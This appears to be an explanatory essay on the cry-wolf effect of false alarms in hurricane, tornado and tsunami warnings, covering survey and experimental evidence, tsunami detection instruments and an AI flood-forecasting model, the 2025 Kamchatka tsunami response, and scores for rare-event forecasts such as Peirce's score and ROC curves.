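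Fran was the stronger storm, though, and even more people might have left if Bertha had not come first. The small number of people who left for Bertha but stayed for Fran is a better clue. Dow reports that 76% did the same thing both times. If all these percentages cover the same people, about 21% left only for Fran and 3%, or roughly eight people, left only for Bertha. Some of those eight will have had reasons other than the false alarm for staying home the second time.

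About a fifth of residents said they would not leave for another hurricane. Most of them thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed false alarms. Residents trusted the Weather Channel more than the governor, and Dow concludes from this that officials had lost credibility. But the researchers interviewed people only after both storms, so they could not measure how much credibility officials had before them.

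### Deaths in places with many false alarms

The first strong evidence of an effect came from death tolls. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used regression to test whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely the areas differ), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The estimates vary with how the researchers drew the areas and how many years of warnings they counted.

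Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. If they are right, the cry-wolf effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of a lower warning threshold.

But Simmons and Sutter inferred whether people ignored warnings from a regression on deaths, without observing it directly, and areas with many false alarms may be deadlier for other reasons. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, point out that the American Southeast has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which raise fears of too many false alarms. It also has many mobile homes, where tornadoes kill more people. Simmons and Sutter controlled for factors such as the strength and frequency of tornadoes, but no set of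 controls covers every way in which places differ.

The weather service has also since changed the area its warnings cover. Until October 2007 it warned whole counties, so most people under a correct warning never saw the tornado. It then switched to smaller areas drawn around each storm, which it expected to cut the area under warning by 70% to 75%, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. People living under the old system probably received far more warnings that came to nothing where they were than the official ratio suggests.

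### Asking people what they did

Trainor and colleagues studied what people did in response to 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers phoned households in the affected area within a month of each event, and the researchers compared the answers from 804 interviews with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, and in particular less likely to have taken shelter.

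People's beliefs about how often false alarms happened did not predict who acted. Interviewers asked them to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas had been false. If false alarms do change behaviour, they may do so without people keeping count of them.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution, with good reason. Their response rate was only 11%. The 804 people lived in just 17 places, so the study could compare at most 17 different ratios, and a few unusual counties might have produced the result. The ratios also included the year of the event itself. If the warning was a false alarm, it raised the county's ratio, and people may have stayed put simply because they saw no tornado.

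Lim and colleagues looked for the same link in 12 south-eastern states in 2016, using four online surveys and 4,162 respondents, and did not find it. The real false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning or how frequent they thought false alarms were. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on average, while the real ratio averaged about 87%, and the correlation between the two was about 0.01. The question was how "frequent" false alarms were, so a person who hears one warning a year might fairly give a low number even if every one is false. Still, people seem to have almost no idea how often their local warnings are wrong.

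Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, as were those who thought the warnings were accurate. Perhaps attentive people both notice false alarms and take shelter, or perhaps some people choose high numbers on any scale.

These surveys could have missed a real effect. The average county had only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less would change its false-alarm ratio by about eight percentage points. For 30% of respondents, every local warning had been false. The official ratio is therefore a rough measure of what each person had experienced, and rough measures tend to make real effects look smaller.

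### Experiments with random assignment

An experiment can avoid the differences between places by assigning false alarms at random. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington did with 354 students. The students played the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students received advice from a computer on when to salt.

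In one version, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. In another, 38 of 56 (68%) were. Students given the version with more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less. The effect was moderate in size, even though the false alarm rates differed by only four percentage points.

The students would have done better to keep following the advice. Salting is worth its cost whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, and even in the worse version 32% of the recommendations were right.

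Compliance did not rise significantly when the computer gave fewer false alarms than normal and so missed more freezes. Lim and colleagues report no significant change, while Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, whose own experiment follows, interpret the same result as a fall in compliance. Telling students the probability of a freeze improved both their compliance and their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

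*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Each participant went through ten imaginary seasons with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in a season of extreme weather. Before each season they saw a forecast, with a warning if the stated chance of extreme weather was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for full protection. A random price then decided whether they got it, so they could not gain by understating its value to them.

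For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received too many warnings and another too few. The false alarm ratio, calculated from the frequencies the researchers report, was about 25% in the accurate group and 58% in the group with too many warnings. In the tenth season, all three groups received accurate forecasts.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average payment after a warning | Average payment with no warning |
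|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms lowered the payment by 25 points, or about 8%. This is a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. Participants who treated the record as the system's true accuracy would have offered about 160 points less, because far fewer of the warnings had come true. Nine rounds may not have given them time to learn this, but they reduced their offers only slightly in response to the errors. Early false alarms lowered offers as much as recent ones, but the experiment took only about ten minutes, so it cannot show how long people remember false alarms outside it.

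Missed events led people to spend more whether or not they received a warning. People in all three groups still relied on the stated probabilities, and a higher probability changed their payment far more than a history of false alarms did. These results come from a game with small sums of money, which involved none of the effort of evacuating a family at night.

### Why the results conflict

The studies are easier to compare if each result is converted to the effect of a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher. Brackets give the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures. This is the range of plausible effects if chance is the only source of error.

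| Study | Outcome | Effect of a ratio 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Took any protective action | Odds 18% lower (6% to 29% lower) |
| Trainor and colleagues | Sheltered instead of doing nothing | Odds 39% lower (22% to 52% lower) |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Took any protective action | Odds 6% higher (3% lower to 15% higher) |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Took any protective action | Odds 3% higher (6% lower to 13% higher) |
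| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Payment after a warning | 2% lower (0.5% to 4% lower) |

The odds are the number of people who act divided by the number who do not. If half of the people under a warning would otherwise act, lowering the odds by 18% means that 45% act.

The ranges for the two tornado studies barely touch, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Lim and colleagues also had enough data to make precise estimates, which suggest that an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported is unlikely.

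Differences between places are a better explanation. Trainor and colleagues compared counties from Minnesota to Mississippi and the Bronx, which differ in their storms, housing and habits as well as in their false alarms. Lim and colleagues stayed within one region and controlled for the state, which removes some of these differences but also leaves less variation in the false alarm ratio. Recall may also matter, because the interviews took place within a month of a known event, while the online surveys could ask about a tornado warning from years before.

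Other researchers have studied how common people think false alarms are. In a 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were common trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less willing to respond to future warnings. A 2017 study of students in Nebraska, by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke, linked the same belief to a lower chance of seeking shelter. But the belief is almost unrelated to how often false alarms actually happen, so cutting them might not change it. People who already distrust forecasters may assume that their warnings are often wrong. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters rated false alarms as less common, which fits this explanation.

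Many studies also measure what people say they will do, which is a poor guide to what they do when a siren sounds. After a false alarm, 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 38% said they would second-guess it.

More worryingly, 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. A survey that measured only whether people eventually took shelter would count them as responding. Checking first is harmless, and perhaps wise, when a tsunami is ten hours away, but on a Mediterranean coast with 15 minutes' notice it could be as deadly as ignoring the warning.

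### Sirens that have never been right

Nearly all these studies concern hazards that do sometimes strike. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people near Seattle, a siren warns of the failure of a dam upstream. It first went off by mistake in July 2020, when a recorded voice told people that the dam had failed. Nautilus counts eight false alarms in four years. The mayor, Jim Ribail, says he drives to the evacuation site each time and "nobody's coming up". One resident, who expected to die the first time, says she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

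This is the clearest example of a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, though it rests on a few people's accounts. The effect is to be expected, because the dam has never failed and every siren has been a false alarm, so residents have good reason to suspect that the next one will be too. The danger is that they would also suspect a false alarm if the dam did break.

Reactions to a single false alarm are more mixed. On 13 January 2018, a phone alert told everyone in Hawaii to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. In a later survey by DeYoung and colleagues, described in Nautilus, one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more prepared to take precautions next time. These were stated intentions, and Hawaii has not had another missile alert to show whether people would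 act on them.

### Does it help to explain what went wrong?

Mackie advises that people usually still respond to a warning if they understand why an earlier alarm was false, but this applies more to single false alarms than to repeated ones. Mackie adds that information after the event can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms, but that warnings of hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time. Mackie's two-page briefing note summarises other research and includes no estimate of how much the information helps.

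When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied. So people distinguish between bad luck and bad judgement, which is indirect evidence that an explanation could move them from one view to the other. But how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they acted on a warning, so changing their view might improve forecasters' reputation without saving lives.

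The weather service has no formal way of telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why, according to Trainor and colleagues. It could test explanations fairly cheaply by sending a short one to some counties and not others, then comparing how people respond to the next warning. For now, there is stronger evidence for giving a probability in advance than for explaining afterwards. Explanations are still worth giving, because they cost little and people who fled for nothing deserve one.

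### How large an effect is defensible?

If half of the people on a coast would act on a warning, the evidence suggests that a 10-point rise in the false alarm ratio would reduce that share by between zero and five percentage points. The upper figure comes from Trainor and colleagues. Lim and colleagues' surveys do not rule out a fall of less than two points, and the British experiment, where payments fell by about 2%, also suggests a small effect, so one or two points is a better guess than five.

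The extra deaths that Simmons and Sutter found imply a larger effect. Even if acting on a warning made people completely safe, the share who act would have to fall from 50% to 44% for deaths to rise by 12%, and to about 35% for them to rise by 29%. If a standard deviation was about 15 points, as in Lim and colleagues' surveys, Trainor and colleagues' estimate gives a fall to 43%. That could explain the 12% rise in deaths, but not the 29% rise. Some of the extra deaths probably come from other differences between places.

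Tsunami warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings. Hawaii had perhaps 16 in half a century, 12 of them false. One more false alarm would raise that ratio from 75% to 76%, and even by Trainor and colleagues' estimate, fewer than one person in 100 would then stop responding. The 5% loss in the earlier threshold calculation looks too high for a coast with a record like this.

It may be too low for a coast that has had only one or two warnings in living memory, because the last false alarm may be all that people there know of the system. None of these studies measured that situation, which is common for tsunamis.

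## Can false alarms be cut without missing more tsunamis?

A warning centre can reduce false alarms by raising its warning threshold, but it will then miss more tsunamis. To reduce one error without increasing the other, it needs better evidence about the wave before it decides whether to warn. Instruments on the deep seafloor provide this evidence and have probably spared Hawaii several evacuations, but they help much less on coasts close to the earthquake. Even with a good forecast, an evacuation can be poorly targeted, as happened in Hawaii and California in July 2025.

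### A higher threshold or better evidence

The invented centre from earlier faces 1,000 earthquakes, 20 of them dangerous, and has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Say it combines its readings into one danger score and warns whenever the score is above a cutoff. Dangerous earthquakes usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, raising the cutoff enough to cut the false alarm rate to 1% also lowers the hit rate to about 83%.

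| | False alarms | Missed tsunamis |
|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 49 | 1 |
| Higher cutoff, same evidence | 10 | 3 to 4 |
| Better evidence | 10 | 1 |

If an evacuation costs $50 million and a tsunami without warning costs $5 billion, the higher cutoff saves about $2 billion in evacuations but adds nearly $12 billion in losses. Better evidence saves about the same amount on evacuations without adding losses, because it separates the two groups of scores more clearly. In this example, the bell curves have to move only about a fifth farther apart.

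If a warning centre has fewer false alarms this decade than last, its instruments may have improved, or its staff may have become more willing to withhold warnings. It is hard to tell which from the centre's record alone, because the record looks the same either way unless a dangerous tsunami has come in the meantime.

### Weighing the water

A passing tsunami slightly raises the pressure on the seafloor because it adds water above. The US measures this change with its DART system. The National Data Buoy Center's *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®) Description* explains that each station has a seafloor recorder, which measures pressure every 15 seconds and converts it to a sea level. The recorder sends its readings by sound to a moored buoy, which relays them to the warning centres by satellite. A tsunami 2 centimetres high changes the pressure under 4,000 metres of water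 by only about one part in 200,000.

A station normally keeps only one reading every 15 minutes. When its software detects an unusual change, the station sends readings every 15 seconds for a few minutes, then one-minute averages for about four hours. Since the second generation of stations came into use in 2005, staff at the centres have also been able to start this mode if they expect a wave.

If the buoys nearest an earthquake record no wave, staff have good reason to cancel the warning. If the buoys do record one, staff can use it to estimate how the seafloor moved, a step scientists call an inversion. Many different seafloor movements might fit the seismic readings, but each would send a different wave past the buoys. A model can therefore find the movement that best matches what the buoys recorded and then calculate the waves it would send to each coast.

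Forecasts become more precise as a tsunami crosses the ocean, because each buoy it reaches provides another measurement. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, writes that forecasts come within 10% to 20% of the observed heights once the centre has the buoy and gauge readings. Forecasts based on seismic readings alone can be several times too high or too low.

Distant coasts gain most from measurements of the wave itself, because they have time to wait for them. The waves from Kamchatka in July 2025 took nearly six hours to reach Hawaii, so forecasters had time to measure them before they arrived.

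### What the buoys have saved

NOAA's *Tsunamis* page credits more accurate forecasts with sparing Hawaii at least three unnecessary evacuations and about $200 million, in 2011 dollars. It also reports that forecasters avoided a false alarm after the 2009 Samoan tsunami and advised necessary evacuations for the 2011 Japanese tsunami. Together, these two cases are more telling than the savings, because if the evidence behind warnings has improved, forecasters should both avoid false alarms and call for evacuations when they are needed.

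The savings figure is less certain. It comes from a 2011 paper by Bernard and Meinig, two of the researchers behind the buoys, and depends on a judgment about what officials would have done without the readings. It also appears to reuse the state's old estimate, since AP put the saving from the withdrawn warning of November 2003 at $68 million, and three times that is $204 million.

The research was cheap even at half the amount. NOAA estimates that developing three generations of instruments between 1996 and 2011 cost $10 million, excluding the cost of building a full network and sending ships to maintain it.

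NOAA also cites an estimate by Jin and Lin (2011) that detection buoys prevent between $2.8 million and $90 million of tsunami damage a year across a region. They got the low figure by assuming that a tsunami comes once in 500 years and that warnings prevent 7% of the damage, and the high figure by assuming that one comes once in 100 years and that warnings prevent 45%. The assumed frequency changes the estimate fivefold and the assumed share of damage prevented changes it about sixfold, so the estimate is of little use until researchers have better figures for both.

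The buoys have not ended false alarms. The full network was in place in February 2010, when Hawaii and Japan evacuated people for waves that were smaller than forecast.

### The American network and its money

The United States had six DART stations in 2001 and 39 by March 2008. The stations are in places that ships seldom visit, and they stop working when buoys break loose or batteries run down. A few years after the expansion, the National Research Council found that 30% or more of the buoys were out of service at any given time, according to HeraldNet's *U.S. tsunami warning system unreliable, report finds*.

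Funding for repairs is still uncertain. In *The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective* (2025), the geologist Lori Dengler wrote that the government shutdown of autumn 2025 would delay DART maintenance. Staff at the warning centres had to keep working without pay, and researchers at NOAA's tsunami research centre had to stop work.

The warning system also nearly lost nine seismic stations in Alaska when NOAA ended the grant of about $300,000 that paid for them. The University of Alaska paid to keep them running until January 2026, according to The Daily World's *Seismic stations to go dark in January, slowing West Coast tsunami alerts*. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Strengthens Commitment to World-Class Tsunami Monitoring and Detection in Pacific* reports that NOAA has since agreed to fund them. These stations matter most in the first five minutes, before the wave has reached any buoy. Without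 them, the centres would have had to decide later or on weaker evidence, which means more false alarms, more missed tsunamis or both.

In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would give NOAA's tsunami programmes $30 million a year from 2027 to 2030. That is $4.235 million more than in 2026, according to the committee's *Committee Passes Cantwell-Led Bipartisan Tsunami Preparedness Bill* (2026), so the 2026 budget was just under $26 million. One statewide evacuation of Hawaii costs more than the 2026 budget, even by the lower of the usual estimates.

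The two American centres also still use separate computer systems and forecast models, so neither can fully take over if the other fails. Dengler (2026), in *You are an essential part of the end-to-end tsunami warning system*, reports that NOAA is in the second year of building a common system and should have it running within a few years. Dengler sits on the panel that recommended the change.

### Why nearby coasts gain least

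The American centres aim to issue a first forecast within five minutes of an earthquake, using only seismic signals, and a forecast of wave heights after about 40 minutes, according to KTVZ, a television station in Oregon. The second forecast is early enough for Hawaii in most cases. It is far too late for a village in the Aleutians, where the first wave may arrive within minutes, or for the coast of Washington if the Cascadia fault just offshore breaks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers After NOAA Cancels Funding for Real-Time Tsunami Alerts* quotes a warning that some communities have as little as 20 minutes to get out.

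On such coasts, the decision to evacuate has to come before the wave reaches any distant buoy. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Indonesia on 14 August 2026, officials issued alerts and evacuation orders within five minutes. Dengler writes that a gauge 34 miles from the epicentre then recorded a wave of 3 feet. No buoy could have measured the wave within those five minutes, and waiting for a reading would have been reckless.

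Japan has tried to shorten the wait by installing instruments on the seafloor. After the 2011 disaster it built S-net, a network of cabled pressure gauges along the Japan Trench, where the great earthquakes of the north-east begin. The gauges sit about 30 kilometres apart, so a tsunami that starts there has only a short distance to travel before it reaches one.

Even so, the gauges cannot measure a tsunami immediately. When an earthquake lifts a patch of seafloor, it lifts the gauge and the water above by about the same amount. The depth of water over the gauge barely changes, so the gauge records almost nothing of the tsunami where it starts. Neighbouring gauges measure the raised water only when it spreads out and passes over them. A very large fault can take five minutes to finish breaking, and the wave needs about five more to travel the 30 kilometres to the next gauge.

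### From waveforms to flood maps

The effect of these ten minutes is clear in the tests of GenTEW, the generative AI model that Oishi and colleagues built for the coast near Sendai. They simulated about 2,000 earthquakes along the Japan Trench, each starting at a random point on the fault and spreading to neighbouring segments in 30-second steps. They then used a physical model to simulate each resulting tsunami as it reached the shore and crossed a stretch of land nearly 8 kilometres across. They trained GenTEW on 1,613 of these cases and kept 200 for the final test.

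GenTEW is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. The researchers adapted it from one of these, Stable Diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by readings from up to 150 offshore instruments, until a map of flood depths remains. Different starting noise gives a different map. The researchers also alter the readings slightly each time to allow for errors in the instruments and the model. One processor makes 51 maps in about 38 seconds. If ten of them show deep water at a school, the forecast chance of that is about 20%.

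The typical error in forecast flood depth falls as readings come in. This result comes from 50 simulated earthquakes that the researchers used to tune the model.

| Minutes after the earthquake | S-net and coastal buoys | Five coastal buoys only |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 5 | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 | 0.5 m | 1.4 m |
| 20 | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
| 30 | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 40 | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |

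With S-net, the forecast barely improves after the first ten minutes. With the five coastal buoys, it takes 30 to 40 minutes to settle, because they float only 10 to 20 kilometres from land and the wave reaches them later. In 2011 the waves took about an hour to reach Sendai, so S-net would have left about 50 minutes for a targeted evacuation, and the buoys would have left 20 to 30.

This error measure counts only land that really flooded, so a model would score no worse for wrongly marking half the city as flooded on every map. A separate comparison over the 200 test cases, 25 minutes after each earthquake, did count false alarms. GenTEW missed less flooded land and marked less dry land as flooded than a fixed map of the 2011 flood did. A fixed map shows too much flooding for most tsunamis and too little for a few, so a reasonably accurate forecast can reduce both errors.

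The comparison favours GenTEW because it ignores one advantage of a fixed map, which people can follow from the first minute. The researchers also counted a place as flooded only if at least half of the maps showed it flooding, but an official trying to save lives should act on a much smaller chance.

Using the real buoy readings from 2011, GenTEW forecast after 25 minutes the chance of water at least 2 metres deep at four primary schools. The chance was 98% at Nakano, 86% at Arahama and 59% at Higashi-Rokugo, which all suffered severe damage, and 14% at Okada, which did not flood severely. A cutoff of 50% sorts the four schools correctly. An official who evacuates whenever the chance is above 1% would evacuate all four, and Okada would have a false alarm. With GenTEW, that official would still have some false alarms, but fewer than with the fixed map.

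Fifty-one maps are also too few for such an official. The smallest nonzero chance they can show is one in 51, or about 2%, so they cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a one in 10,000 chance. This is easy to fix, since a single processor could make 500 maps in about six minutes.

More seriously, the same method generated both the training and test cases. The 2011 test is not fully independent either, because the layout of the simulated fault follows a reconstruction of the 2011 earthquake. Oishi and colleagues acknowledge that the model depends on its training cases and could fail in an unexpected earthquake. The forecast also has to reach people, and the corrected warnings of 2011 mostly did not.

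### Kamchatka, 29 July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time, was the largest anywhere since 2011. It tested the whole Pacific warning system, which had far better instruments than in 1986.

The first estimate was again too low. Nine minutes after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) gave a magnitude of 8.0 and named only Russia and Japan as at risk within three hours. At 2:16 p.m. the centre raised its estimate to 8.7, more than ten times the energy, and forecast waves of 1 to 3 metres for parts of Hawaii and Japan. The warning for Hawaii followed at 2:43 p.m. By 3:07 p.m. instruments had recorded a tsunami, and the centre had extended its forecast to most of the Pacific.

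The National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami* reports that the DART station nearest the earthquake recorded a wave of 0.9 metres, the second largest any DART station has measured, and that the others recorded 2 to 28 centimetres. IntelliNews' *Chile lifts tsunami alert after Russian earthquake sparks mass evacuation* (2025) gives the highest levels for Chile and Ecuador.

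| Coast | Forecast at 3:07 p.m. | Highest reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1 to 3 m | 1.7 m at Kahului, Maui |
| Chile | 1 to 3 m | 2.4 m at Boyeruca |
| Ecuador | over 3 m | 1.3 m in the Galápagos |
| Russia | over 3 m | splashes up to 19 m in the northern Kurils |

The Russian figure is a height on land, so it can't be compared with the others. The forecast for Ecuador was more than double the measured height, but the forecasts for Hawaii and Chile were already correct about four hours before the waves reached Hawaii and much longer before they reached Chile.

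### Who had to leave

In Hawaii, sirens sounded statewide every hour until shortly before the waves arrived. According to Businger, schools and state offices closed early, hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines cancelled flights, and cruise ships left port without hundreds of their passengers. Traffic stood still on Oahu, including near south shores where nobody noticed a wave. Nobody died and the flooding reached only some car parks and marinas, but a larger wave could have caught people in the stopped traffic, as it could have in 1986.

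Chile evacuated about 1.5 million people. IntelliNews reports that the authorities suspended public transport and emptied five prisons, and that the emergency alert system failed on one phone network. Most of the evacuation went without serious trouble.

In northern California the problem was a rule that the National Tsunami Warning Center must give the whole coast between two fixed points the same alert level. Its models predicted waves of up to 5 feet at Trinidad, in the north of Humboldt County, and the next fixed point is Cape Mendocino, well to the south. At 8:27 p.m. local time the centre therefore put the whole stretch under a warning, although Dengler writes that waves of more than a foot were unlikely along most of it.

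Phones across two counties then displayed "You are in danger". The map on the official website shaded whole weather zones, which in places extend more than ten miles inland and to elevations of over a thousand feet. Tourists fled a district of Arcata, and their cars slowed rescuers on the way to an earlier accident. Some people who should have left stayed. Dengler notes that officials had known about the wording, the boundaries and the map since the December 2024 warning but had not changed them.

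### Was it a false alarm?

Wiens argued at the time that the Hawaiian warning was not a false alarm, and this is right for the north-facing harbours. Gauges there measured 0.9 metres at Hanalei, 1.2 at Haleiwa, 1.5 at Hilo and 1.7 at Kahului, against a forecast of 1 to 3 metres. American centres issue a warning when they expect more than about 1 metre, so the measurements supported both the forecast and the alert level.

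The waves did little damage, so the warning was a false alarm if judged by damage. On the south shores it was a false alarm by any definition, because a family there left home for a wave that nobody saw. In California the same warning was correct at Crescent City, where the water rose 1.13 metres, but false for most of the Humboldt coast. Most of the needless evacuation that day happened because the alert covered too wide an area, and over-forecasting the wave played a smaller part.

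Businger blames the state's civil defence for sounding every siren although the centre had pointed to harbours facing north and north-west. But by Businger's own account, the centre's warning advised urgent action throughout Hawaii, so the centre shares the responsibility.

A reader commented below Businger's column that tsunamis are known to wrap around islands, that bays can amplify them in one place and leave the next almost untouched, and that deep-ocean buoys cannot show for certain what will happen on a particular beach. The reader added that the repeated sirens also reached divers and people without a phone signal. The reader is right about the physics. Waves hundreds of kilometres long bend easily around an island, and one calm evening on the south shores is weak evidence that the next tsunami will spare them.

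The objection justifies the first statewide warning better than it justifies the hours that followed. Forecasters had more than four hours of readings between the warning and the first wave. Under the cost-loss rule, people on the south shores should have evacuated only if the chance of a dangerous wave there was above the threshold for those shores. Researchers could estimate that chance by running the model on past tsunamis and comparing its forecasts with gauge readings from south-facing coasts. If the forecasts proved reliable, Hawaii could leave those coasts out of the evacuation on such days without missing more tsunamis. If they did not, narrowing the alert would be like raising the threshold, which cuts false alarms at the risk of missing more tsunamis.

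### Smaller areas and quicker endings

Evacuating by height and distance from the sea is easier to defend, because it depends less on the details of each wave. Dengler (2026), in *Tsunami Week Wrap 2026*, reproduces a map of the Humboldt Bay region that shows only the strip next to the sea at risk from a distant tsunami, even one as large as Alaska's in 1964. The much wider zone behind it applies to an earthquake on the nearby Cascadia fault. A phone alert that named the strip would have kept most of Arcata at home. Wood and colleagues drew the same distinction when they estimated the cost of evacuating California.

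Using two maps has a risk. Someone who has learned that their street is safe from a tsunami that starts in Alaska may stay there when the ground shakes, even though they should run.

Quicker cancellation also reduces the disruption a warning causes, but warnings are hardest to cancel quickly when there is a real tsunami of moderate size. Officials can cancel without waiting if the buoys record nothing. When buoys do record a wave, they can show that the first crest has passed but reveal little about how long a harbour will keep sloshing. At Sendai in 2010, the largest wave came hours after the first. Hawaii waited about three hours and twenty minutes after the first waves were due before downgrading its warning to an advisory, which seems cautious but not excessive.

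Chile lifted its alert nearly 37 hours after the earthquake, while Mexico and Ecuador had lifted theirs the evening before. President Gabriel Boric told critics it was "better to err on the side of caution". The waves took much of the 37 hours to cross the Pacific, and Chile had recorded higher water than Ecuador. But the navy published its readings nearly 24 hours after the earthquake, and people then waited about 13 more hours, many through a second night.

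## How do you score warnings of events that rarely happen?

When an event is rare, a forecaster can be right nearly all the time by never predicting it. A useful score must therefore count hits and false alarms separately, and forecasters have disagreed since 1884 about how to combine them. Even with a good score, it takes about 30 disasters to tell a very good warning centre from a fairly good one.

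### Finley's tornadoes

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting whether conditions in each of 18 American districts were favourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives three months of his results.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported that his tornado forecasts had been right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

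Accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If Finley had never forecast a tornado, he would have avoided 72 false alarms and missed 28 more tornadoes, so he would have made fewer errors. The invented tsunami centre from earlier is right after 95% of earthquakes, and a centre that never warned would be right after 98%, even though following the first centre's warnings gives 85% of the benefit of perfect foresight. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as events become rarer, accuracy depends less on whether the forecaster catches any of them.

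### Peirce's score

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 54.9%, and his false alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%, so his score is 0.52. Someone who always warns or never warns scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that somebody guessing makes the rest, warning on a share *r* of occasions. Then

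hit rate = *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*

false alarm rate = (1 − *i*)*r*

and subtracting one from the other leaves *i*. Finley did as well as someone who had perfect knowledge on 52% of occasions and guessed on the other 48%, warning about one time in 18.

The score can be calculated without estimating costs, but it still weighs misses against false alarms, and the weight depends on how rare dangerous earthquakes are. In the tsunami example, with 20 dangerous earthquakes and 980 harmless ones, a miss lowers the score as much as 49 false alarms do. If an evacuation costs $50 million and a tsunami without warning costs $5 billion, as assumed earlier, a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so a centre that aimed for the highest score would warn too seldom. On a coast where one earthquake in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss lowers the score as much as 999 false alarms do, so with the same costs the centre would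 warn too often.

Gilbert's own score counts only the occasions with a warning or a tornado, and subtracts the hits that luck would have produced. Finley gets 0.22. The invented tsunami centre gets 0.26, against 0.90 on Peirce's score, because Gilbert's method compares its 49 false alarms with its 19 hits, while Peirce's compares them with 980 harmless earthquakes. Gilbert's score is closer to what the public experiences, but Peirce's is the better guide for an official when evacuating does little harm compared with the disaster.

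Peirce's score also depends on which occasions are counted. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, it approaches the hit rate when events are rare. If the tsunami centre added to its records 9,000 small earthquakes that nobody would have warned about, its false alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.5% and its score would rise from 0.90 to 0.945. Two centres' scores are therefore comparable only if both count the same kind of earthquake.

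### The ROC curve

All these scores describe a forecaster who uses one warning threshold. A relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. These are four points on the invented centre's curve, based on the same bell curves of danger scores as before.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Peirce's score | False alarms per 1,000 earthquakes | False alarm ratio |
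|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 0.58 | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.82 | 10 | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.90 | 49 | 72% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.79 | 196 | 91% |

A centre that raises its threshold moves to a different point on the same curve, while better instruments give it a higher curve. Forecasters often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) point out in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that a centre cannot increase this area by changing its threshold. The curve can therefore show whether a centre with fewer false alarms has improved or has only become more reluctant to warn. But drawing it requires a recorded danger score for every earthquake, including those the centre said nothing about.

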